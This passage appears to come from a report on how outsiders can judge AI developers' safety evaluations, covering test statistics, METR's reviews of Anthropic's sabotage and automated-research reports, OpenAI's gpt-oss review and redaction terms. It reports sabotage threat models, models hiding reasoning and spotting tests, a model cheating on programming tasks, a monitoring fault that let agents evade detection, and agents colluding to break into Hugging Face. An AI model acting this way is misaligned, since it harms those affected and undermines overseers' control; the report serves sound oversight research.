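Finding the harmful runs the grader missed is much harder. The 1,970 runs it passed would contain about 14 harmful ones if its sensitivity were 60%, and about 48 if it were 30%. A random sample of 200 would include one or two in the first case and about five in the second, too few for a confident estimate. The reviewers could read more transcripts, or mix in some they know to be harmful and count how many the grader flags. But transcripts written for this purpose may be easier to detect than harmful ones the agent produced itself.

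The correction assumes that people judge correctly what counts as harmful, and that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on these runs as on the runs that people used to check it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly the second assumption can fail. On a scale from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), the same grader scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers to a set of biology questions and 0.09 when marking another's. When Fiedler applied one set of error rates to both models, a corrected comparison could give high confidence that the worse model was better. A developer that last checked its grader on an older model should therefore check it again on the new one.

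Reviewers also need the definition of failure the grader used. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts failures in three ways: harmful answers only; harmful answers plus any failure to refuse; and all of those plus gibberish. Each gives a different failure rate for the same transcripts. The network agent's developer might not count switching off monitoring for ten seconds as harmful, but a customer's security team probably would.

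### What a clean result can prove

The developer's original result was 300 jobs without a harmful act. If the agent did harm in 1% of jobs, the chance of 300 clean ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The result therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the harm rate. For any test with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this bound. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, similarly finds that a tester needs 299 clean prompts to keep the risk of wrongly passing a model with a 1% harm rate below 5%.

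The true rate could be far below 1%, or even zero, but the test does not rule out a rate just under 1%, which would mean nearly 10,000 harmful acts over a million jobs. To support its claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000, the developer would need about 3,000 jobs without a harmful act. To support a claim of fewer than 1 in a million, it would need about 3 million.

The upper bound of 1% also depends on four assumptions:

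- The 300 jobs were independent of each other.
- They resembled the jobs that customers will give the agent.
- The staff who read the transcripts missed nothing.
- Customers will use the same version of the agent, with the same tools and settings.

Test results are often not statistically independent because testers run the same task many times. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that failures clustered in a small number of prompts. With three samples each, about 82% of prompt-model combinations produced no failures, while several prompts failed every time. If the developer had run 30 jobs ten times each, and the agent always behaved the same way on the same job, the developer would have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 10%.

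The second assumption was wrong in the invented case. On jobs rebuilt from customers' records, the estimated rate was 1.7% or more, which is above the supposed upper bound. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because an agent with a rate of 1.7% would complete 300 jobs without a harmful act less than 1% of the time. The arithmetic was right for the simulated jobs, but the developer could learn little from it about real ones. As for the third assumption, if the staff would have noticed only half of all harmful acts, the bound would double to 2%.

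NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on all questions of that kind. The second has a wider margin of error, so two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly in general. Safety claims are nearly always about this general accuracy. Only 16% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

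Testing only one answer per question can also be very misleading for a product with many users. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Larger commercial models may be more resistant, but testing one answer per request would mislead in the same way.

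Some methods can estimate rare harms without millions of runs. Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal calculations to make it misbehave more often, then calculated the original model's rate from the results. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast what would happen with up to a thousand times as many queries. Both methods rely on assumptions, and the first needs access to the model's internals.

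### Whether the threshold came first

A company that sets its threshold after seeing the score can always pass. Under STREAM, a developer states which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before or after the test. In a sample entry by McCaslin and colleagues, the developer registers with an outside party that a score below 60%, the average for science students, would be strong evidence against expert-level skill. Reviewers should ask for a dated record of this kind. They should also ask for a list of every test the company ran, because a company that runs ten tests and reports only the best three can still meet a threshold it fixed in advance.

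A threshold set before testing can still be ambiguous. The invented developer chose a threshold of 50% long before it tested the agent, which succeeded in 35% of its attempts. With 100 attempts, the margin of error puts the true success rate between about 26% and 45%, so the agent seems to be safely below the threshold. But the developer's safety framework does not specify whether 50% is the success rate for one attempt or for everything an attacker might try.

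An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has a 35% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 27%, so the attacker succeeds at least once about 73% of the time. With only two attempts, the chance of success is about 58%, which is still enough to pass the threshold.

Independence is again the doubtful assumption. The agent might always succeed against 35 of the practice networks and never against the other 65, because those lack the weakness it knows how to exploit. The figure would then stay at 35% even with three attempts. The true figure is probably somewhere between 35% and the one that assumes independence. The developer made only one attempt at each network, so its data can't narrow that range, and the reviewers should ask for repeated attempts at the same networks. They would also need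 to know whether a failed attempt alerts the defenders, which would make the next one harder.

Whether the developer must add safeguards depends on whether the result is based on one attempt or several. If the developer chooses between them only after seeing the 35% result, it has in effect set the threshold afterwards. Its claim was about what an attacker could do with the agent, so several attempts seem the more natural reading.

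### What result would have changed the decision

Reviewers should ask the people who made the decision what they would have done if the results had been different. Would they have held back the agent if it had broken into 55 practice networks instead of 35? If they would have said the networks were too easy, then the test could never have stopped the release, and the actual result did not really support it either. Mowshowitz asked the same thing about Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

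Kaur gives a way to measure how much a test can contribute. A clean result is informative only if a dangerous model is less likely to produce it than a safe one. Suppose a team of attackers can get harmful behaviour out of 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous drop to a ninth of what they were. If the team could instead succeed against 85% of safe models, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. When a company advertises how often its testers succeed against dangerous models, readers therefore also need the success rate against safe models to interpret a clean result.

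Even a large benchmark can be weak by this measure. Suppose reviewers want to know whether a model does harm once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. By Kaur's calculation, 520 prompts with no harmful response reduce the odds of the higher rate by only about 23%. The same number of prompts gives much stronger evidence about more common harms.

After going through the steps, the reviewers of the network agent can tell the developer that its first claim failed on realistic jobs and that its second holds only if attackers don't retry. The developer might then add safeguards, such as a human check before the agent changes any security setting, and test again. It might also argue that most of the roughly 34 harmful acts were trivial. That could be true, but the reviewers should then ask for a definition of a serious act and apply it to both sets of jobs.

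### What a company should report

Most outsiders will see only the published report, so they can take these steps only if it contains enough detail. STREAM sets out 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark. They cover details such as an example question, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the elicitation method, the scoring method, the margin of error, and the result that would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can give it to an independent party, which confirms in the report that it received the information.

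Reed and colleagues applied the STREAM standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed available, and they predated STREAM. None included an example question, fully described the elicitation or specified a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions. Each did some things better than the others, so the companies could have improved their reports considerably by adopting each other's practices. For one virology test, for instance, Google gave margins of error but left out the human experts' scores, while the other two companies did the opposite.

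McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM grades the reporting of tests, not their quality. A full report can therefore still describe a bad test, and a high grade is no evidence that a model is safe. STREAM also covers only one kind of test, so reviewers of an agent like the one in the example would have to add their own items, such as how many attempts the agent had and how realistic its surroundings were.

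### What no review of tests can settle

Reviewers can check only the tests that somebody thought to run. The network agent's developer tested for deleted data and disabled monitoring. Nobody tested whether the agent would copy one customer's passwords into another customer's records, and reading the 2,000 transcripts more carefully would not show how often it might, because those jobs never gave it the chance. Reviewers can ask which dangers the company considered and left out, and invite people from other fields to add to the list, though it will still be incomplete. A hospital's network manager, for example, would probably think of dangers that an AI researcher would not.

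Some harms are also too rare to measure with any affordable test. Kaur compares two possible rates of harm for a model, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, Kaur calculates, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful response would not halve the odds that it is the true rate. A more skilful method of attack would help more than a longer list of prompts. For the rarest and worst harms, a company will need other evidence, such as evidence that its safeguards work even if the model misbehaves.

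A test also cannot cover uses that do not exist yet. Customers may connect the agent to tools the developer has never seen, and attackers may find a way to draw out abilities that every tester missed. Monitoring after release can catch some of these problems, but only after the harm has begun.

Finally, no one can determine from statistics alone how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the developer fixed the agent and showed convincingly that it did harm in only 1 in 1,000 jobs. It would still do harm in about 1,000 of every million jobs. A shop might accept that risk in return for cheaper maintenance and a hospital might not, even if both understood the evidence correctly.

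## What outside reviewers found in developers' own assessments

Outside reviewers have checked several developers' self-assessments and published their findings. METR did most of this work, largely on Anthropic's risk reports. In each of its four most detailed reviews of those reports, METR agreed that the overall risk was low. But it also found factual errors, disputed much of the reasoning, and once concluded that Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support the company's conclusion.

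METR sorts its disagreements by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion, a significant one makes part of the argument meaningfully uncertain, and a critical one would probably change that conclusion. METR reported no critical issues in the three detailed reviews it published between October 2025 and May 2026.

### Sabotage by Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's pilot report of October 2025 dealt with sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not quite negligible. They considered nine ways sabotage could happen. For example, a model might hide weaknesses in code, poison the training data of later models or copy itself out of the company's control.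 Their case relied mainly on three claims about Claude Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing complex tasks.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a process that lasted about two months. Anthropic supplied the full text of its report, a draft of an internal critique by its own staff, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its threshold for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny. Two of these assumptions were that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently weaken a relevant ability, and that training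 had not penalised the model for writing about deception in its reasoning.

The second assumption matters because a model punished in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Staff who monitor its reasoning would then see nothing wrong. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR attributed the first answer to miscommunication inside Anthropic. A reader of the public report could not have caught the mistake, and Anthropic might not have caught it either if METR had accepted the first answer.

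METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen what their employer had written. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact them privately. METR had completed only one such interview by publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a very small sample, but the method is a good one for other review bodies to copy.

METR agreed with the overall conclusion of Anthropic's report. Of the 16 claims it graded, it agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with two. Its main disagreement was about how much thinking deception requires. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not carry out a complicated deception without leaving traces in its reasoning. METR replied that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a goal, might not be complicated. The model could have learned to do either automatically, without writing about it. If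 so, the alignment tests were weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still thought this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities and METR's own experience with earlier models.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues with Anthropic's report, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic rewrote its report in response to many of the comments, but some of the issues in the final version were new, so the drop of 11 is not a count of the problems Anthropic fixed.

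METR had to take some of the evidence on trust. For instance, it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessor, although that estimate was important to METR's view of the model's abilities. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

### A stronger model and weaker evidence

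In February 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its new sabotage report covered eight ways a catastrophe might begin. METR received the full report, including five passages Anthropic withheld from the public, as well as a draft of another internal critique and answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two major disagreements.

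The first was about Anthropic's alignment tests. Many of these used artificial scenarios, and METR expected the model to recognise some of them as tests. Anthropic had not studied in depth how often this happened or how it changed the model's behaviour. METR also knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. On one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of attempts, probably more than twice as often as its predecessor, although METR warned that the comparison was not rigorous. None of this amounted to a plan for sabotage, but tests that missed these faults might also have missed worse ones. METR marked itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from such tests.

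METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which METR did not trust to catch a dangerous new ability.

Anthropic's private answers to METR sometimes eased one concern and raised another. Opus 4.6 had done much better than earlier models on a test of completing a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

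METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. That is reasonable evidence, but reviewers advising on whether to launch the model would not have had it. It is also weaker evidence about sabotage inside Anthropic, where a model may have access to more sensitive systems than customers give it.

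Anthropic revised the report after seeing the first draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues. METR (2026) published both versions of the review, so readers can see which criticisms the company answered. One criticism that Anthropic answered was that its argument considered only misaligned goals that arise from reinforcement learning, when a model might also acquire them earlier in training. Other criticisms remained in the second version, along with practical recommendations. For example, METR suggested that Anthropic monitor nearly all of its staff's Claude Code sessions instead of about a tenth.

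### The survey of 16 employees

The same survey was even more important in Anthropic's separate *Risk Report* of February 2026. In one section, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the older tests that they no longer showed what it could not do, so Anthropic surveyed its staff. The main question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met the threshold.

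METR examined this claim between March and May 2026. Anthropic gave it the survey questions, summaries of follow-up conversations, some results from internal monitoring for faster AI progress, and an internal review. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several faults in the survey.

At first, three of the 16 employees said the model was likely to meet the description within three months, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the other 11, whose answers were reassuring. Employees may find it harder to insist on an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in this case, but it had read only summaries.

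One of the five never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and it counted the missing answer as a no. METR's review of the sabotage report, published in March, had said that all five changed their answers. METR learned otherwise only when it asked about the survey a second time. Reviewers who work from a company's summary can repeat its mistakes, so they should ask for the original responses when a conclusion relies on only a few.

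The survey's wording was a more serious problem. The most reassuring answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero. The form also told employees that Anthropic would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached a threshold, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had actually taken 19% longer.

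METR's broadest objection would have applied even if the survey had been perfect. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up progress dramatically long before that. The danger Anthropic described could still arise if models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people only chose the direction.

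METR concluded that the evidence in the report was "inadequate" and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. Without that outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information, and would have classed some of the issues as critical if Anthropic had not provided it.

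Anthropic responded mainly by agreeing to correct its account of the survey. In its updated review, METR removed one significant and one minor issue in anticipation of that correction, but kept its objections to the survey's design and to the argument about full automation. METR told readers to rely on the original review, which assessed the report as Anthropic first published it. This is a sensible policy because otherwise a company could publish a weak report, fix it under review, and be judged only on the corrected text.

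### How close Anthropic was to a threshold

METR's point about partial automation soon became important. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

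The two versions do not strictly contradict each other, but the public one sounds much more certain. The difference matters because one of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling in the speed of AI progress. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Testing a model would not have revealed this discrepancy, which METR found because it could compare Anthropic's public account with its internal one.

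METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was METR's most consequential disagreement so far, because thresholds are supposed to determine what the company does next.

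In the wider assessment published the same day, most of the METR team judged that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks that are easy to specify and mark. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. The benchmark analysis was also sensitive to an assumption about how difficult the tasks were. Other assumptions, most of which METR said fitted the data about equally well, gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

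Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the review and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, accepted many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because METR had to leave out most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic did not change its position when it released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after METR's review.

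METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report, but with much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review "relatively lightweight". Reviewers who have only a company's report can test its logic but will struggle to find factual errors. METR discovered the mistake about training pressure and the missing survey answer by asking follow-up questions, and neither was visible in the reports.

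### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

Anthropic's reviewers commented on models already in use, but outside reviewers of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gave their advice before its release in August 2025, and OpenAI changed its tests as a result. The timing was especially important because once people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer cannot withdraw it or stop them from retraining it.

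OpenAI found that the ordinary version of gpt-oss was below its "High" threshold in all three areas it tracks: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The version it retrained for harmful use was also below that threshold in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

METR (2025) reviewed the method and results, and sent 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. METR's remit was narrow, and OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope. SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang also took part. According to OpenAI's published account of the model, the outside reviewers made 22 recommendations in total. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

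Some of these changes made the tests more demanding. For instance, OpenAI added training data about correcting laboratory procedures and replaced an out-of-date virology test. It also clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources. OpenAI published its reasons for rejecting other recommendations, which lets readers challenge those reasons. Otherwise, a company could adopt only the easier recommendations and still claim to have followed the reviewer's advice.

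This is probably the best example so far of outsiders improving a developer's tests before a release. But the outsiders did not repeat the retraining, and nobody asked METR to judge whether OpenAI should release the model, so OpenAI drew the conclusion itself.

### Reviews that start from the reviewer's own questions

A company that writes the argument also decides which dangers reviewers examine. In an early 2026 pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR instead chose one question for all four. It assessed how likely the AI agents the companies used internally were to start operating outside the companies' control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers a four-week period. METR reported that the companies had withheld no other information important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

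Asking every company the same question makes it harder for any of them to steer reviewers away from a subject it would rather not discuss. It also makes gaps easier to notice, since reviewers who get a particular record from one company know to ask the others for theirs. The disadvantage is that reviewers may have no specific company claim to confirm or reject.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine the agents' behaviour. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They found that roughly 700 agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, had worked together towards goals they could not have reached alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’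 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents had coordinated for several days on an unauthorised message board.

An investigation like this examines what agents did in real use, so it avoids one of the main weaknesses of safety evaluations, which is that a test may not resemble ordinary use. But it comes too late to prevent the harm. A similar inquiry into incidents involving Anthropic's agents was announced in September 2026 but had not led to a published report by November 5, the date of the latest entry in METR's *Updates*.

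METR has also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. It found gaps in both companies' systems, and OpenAI has since widened its monitoring.

### What the reviews changed

The table leaves out the lightweight review of August's misalignment section, the study of four companies and the incident investigation, which were different kinds of work.

| Subject of the review | Reviewers' view of the overall conclusion | What the company changed | Timing |
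|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Corrected its account of training and answered many other criticisms | Published in October 2025, when both models were already in use |
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, with two major disagreements | Revised the report, which settled 2 significant and 6 minor issues | Published in March 2026, after weeks of public use |
| Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report | Agreed to correct its account of the survey | Published in May 2026, after months of public use |
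| Automated research by the models of July 2026 | Agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might have crossed a threshold | Did not change its judgement for the next model | Published in November 2026, nearly four months after the date it assessed |
| Retraining of gpt-oss | Gave no verdict on the release | Acted on 11 of 22 recommendations | Advice given before the release in August 2025 |

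METR never rejected Anthropic's overall conclusion about risk. It also disagreed outright with none of the 36 claims it graded in the first three reviews. It agreed with 28, mostly agreed with 6 and was uncertain about 2. These grades make Anthropic's own assessments look slightly better than they were, because they apply to reports that Anthropic had revised, or was expected to revise, after hearing METR's criticisms.

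So much agreement could mean that the reviewers were too lenient or that the models were not very dangerous. Opus 4 made frequent mistakes on long tasks, and a reviewer who called it a serious risk of catastrophe would probably have been wrong. METR was also willing to embarrass Anthropic by calling its evidence inadequate. The early reviews are a weak test of independence, though, because METR could criticise the reasoning without having to ask Anthropic to stop anything. METR will face a harder test when it thinks a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees.

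The disagreements have become more serious as the models have improved. In 2025 METR found Anthropic's evidence reasonably complete. In March 2026 it had major doubts about two parts of the argument, in May it found the evidence inadequate, and in November it questioned Anthropic's judgment about whether it had crossed a threshold. Four reviews are too few to establish a trend, and they covered different subjects. But readers who saw only the words "METR agrees that the risk is low" would have missed this change.

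A review body could require reviewers to judge separately whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion and whether they believe the conclusion for any other reason. METR did this in May 2026 and found that Anthropic's evidence did not support the company's conclusion, but believed the conclusion for other reasons. If METR had given only its final verdict, Anthropic would have received credit for evidence that METR and the public had supplied.

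The companies often changed their reports, and OpenAI changed its tests. There is no public evidence that any of these reviews delayed a release. The first three reviews of Anthropic's reports could not have, since the models were already public. OpenAI did postpone gpt-oss in July 2025, when Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He did not mention the outside reviewers, so crediting them with the delay would be speculative.

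The record is also narrow, because METR did most of the work and most of it concerned Anthropic, which volunteered. It leaves out developers that have never commissioned a published review of this kind, and they may have more to hide. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and said in October that it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Reviews from several organisations would help show how much of the record so far reflects METR's particular methods and judgement.

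### Whether METR provides oversight

In May 2024, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in an online post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that METR had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. She described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots and research collaborations. METR lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation and had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release.

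After METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, some readers asked about OpenAI's right to approve the text. Lucas Sato of METR replied that such a review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

METR now publishes verdicts on companies' risk reports and investigates incidents, and it has given written testimony to the US Senate. In the six months to August 2026, it raised about $71 million in commitments for this and other work. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Scripps News, calls it an "independent monitoring group".

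Two of the three limits Barnes described in 2024 have loosened. METR can publish its main conclusions, although a company can still remove confidential evidence, and its access at Anthropic is far better. The third limit has hardly changed. METR's findings may influence a release, but no company has to wait for them or act on them. In Bovens's terms, METR can now question Anthropic and pass judgement on its answers, but the only consequence it can impose is bad publicity.

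Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk that people lose control of AI. Companies do not make standardised claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but METR had no such rules for deciding whether a survey of 16 people was good enough. It had to use its own judgement, and another competent reviewer might have reached a different verdict.

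## Publishing findings when the company can ask for cuts

METR's reviewers had to rely heavily on their own judgement, so readers can check a verdict only if they can see the evidence behind it. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators were not lying, but they could form their own view of the hard scientific questions and tell more easily which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the company.

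A company that shows reviewers confidential information usually keeps some right to redact it from the published report. Even METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, which Cotra thinks came fairly close to the ideal, left out the prompts and code the investigators used.

### Why companies ask for cuts

Some cuts protect people outside the company. A report on whether an AI model can help someone make biological weapons should not include laboratory steps that a terrorist could follow, and transcripts of real use may contain customers' private messages.

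Other cuts protect the company's own security. In a pilot inside Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting made the company's systems mislabel the activity of internal AI agents, which could then escape monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* now describes this fault, but publishing it while it still worked would have shown attackers how to avoid detection. The fault was also embarrassing. If the rules allow security cuts, a company could reasonably remove the instructions for exploiting such a fault, but it could also hide that the fault existed, which is usually unreasonable.

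Trade secrets are harder to separate from findings. Anthropic says it cannot publicly share some information, such as information about computing power and training. According to METR, Anthropic said its heavy cuts to the November assessment of AI's effect on its research were aimed at "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is plausible, because any rival would want good evidence about what makes research faster. But the subject was also awkward for Anthropic, which was close to one of its own thresholds. Outsiders cannot check whether each cut served the stated purpose.

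Companies also worry about lawsuits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Lawyers who fear that a critical review will be used against their client have a reason to ask for large cuts, however much the public would gain from reading the full review.

### What the agreements allow

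The terms differ a good deal, even between reviews of the same company.

| Review | What the company may remove | What the reviewers may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Non-public information in predefined categories; Anthropic decides what falls within them | Whether Anthropic made cuts, and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | OpenAI may request cuts of intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
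| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from late 2026 | OpenAI may request cuts of confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| METR's study of four companies, early 2026 | Each company could remove any non-public information about itself, or withdraw without anyone being told | METR noted cuts only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions |
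| METR on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve the text and could block conclusions that relied on non-public information | METR explained these terms in the published report |

Predefined categories of information that a company can cut may be broad. Amodei's proposal in September listed information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. Almost anything a company keeps to itself could count as commercially sensitive. In November, METR said Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information". Anthropic could remove the reasons for METR's verdict but not the verdict.

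OpenAI may only "request" that Transluce cut material from its findings, which sounds weaker than a right to require cuts. But Transluce warns that this clause could limit how much of its evidence it can share. Transluce can contest a cut through the same process it would use to contest a refusal of access.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a bigger restriction, because it excludes a whole subject, even when the details are harmless. If OpenAI's alignment tests worked well on its released models and badly on an unreleased one, Transluce could publish only the good results, along with a statement that restrictions had affected its conclusions. OpenAI has a fair interest in keeping rivals from learning what its next model can do, but it could protect that interest by delaying publication for a few months. Transluce could then publish even if the model was still unreleased.

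Apollo's terms are better as written, since OpenAI has agreed not to ask for cuts merely because a finding looks bad. But a company is unlikely to give that as its reason, so the clause will help only if somebody can question the reasons the company does give. In each of its two planned reports, Apollo will also list the questions it could not assess.

Readers of METR's study of four companies cannot tell how much was left out. The companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But any company could have left the study silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot know whether other companies also took part. METR did not mark every cut. It also admitted to holding back in ways that no redaction clause would reveal. It challenged redactions only when it felt strongly, and left out some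 unflattering claims that were neither firmly defensible nor very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies.

OpenAI was one of the four companies, but a month after that report appeared, OpenAI insisted on approving METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of the review. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, as Sato had with GPT-5. This was good advice because an informal understanding is most likely to break down when the findings are bad.

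### Using what employees say

Apollo's agreement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, also bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless the company formally states that the information is true (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reads the monitoring system's alerts at weekends. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this, or check the records of when staff opened the alerts. There is a case for the rule, because one engineer may be mistaken or out of date, and a company will find it harder to deny a statement it has signed.

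The rule also gives the company control over some of the most useful evidence reviewers can get. Few people may know about the weekend gap, so a request for attestation could reveal who mentioned it. After the dismissals at OpenAI, staff may well worry about being identified. If the records lie outside the agreed access, Apollo cannot confirm the gap independently.

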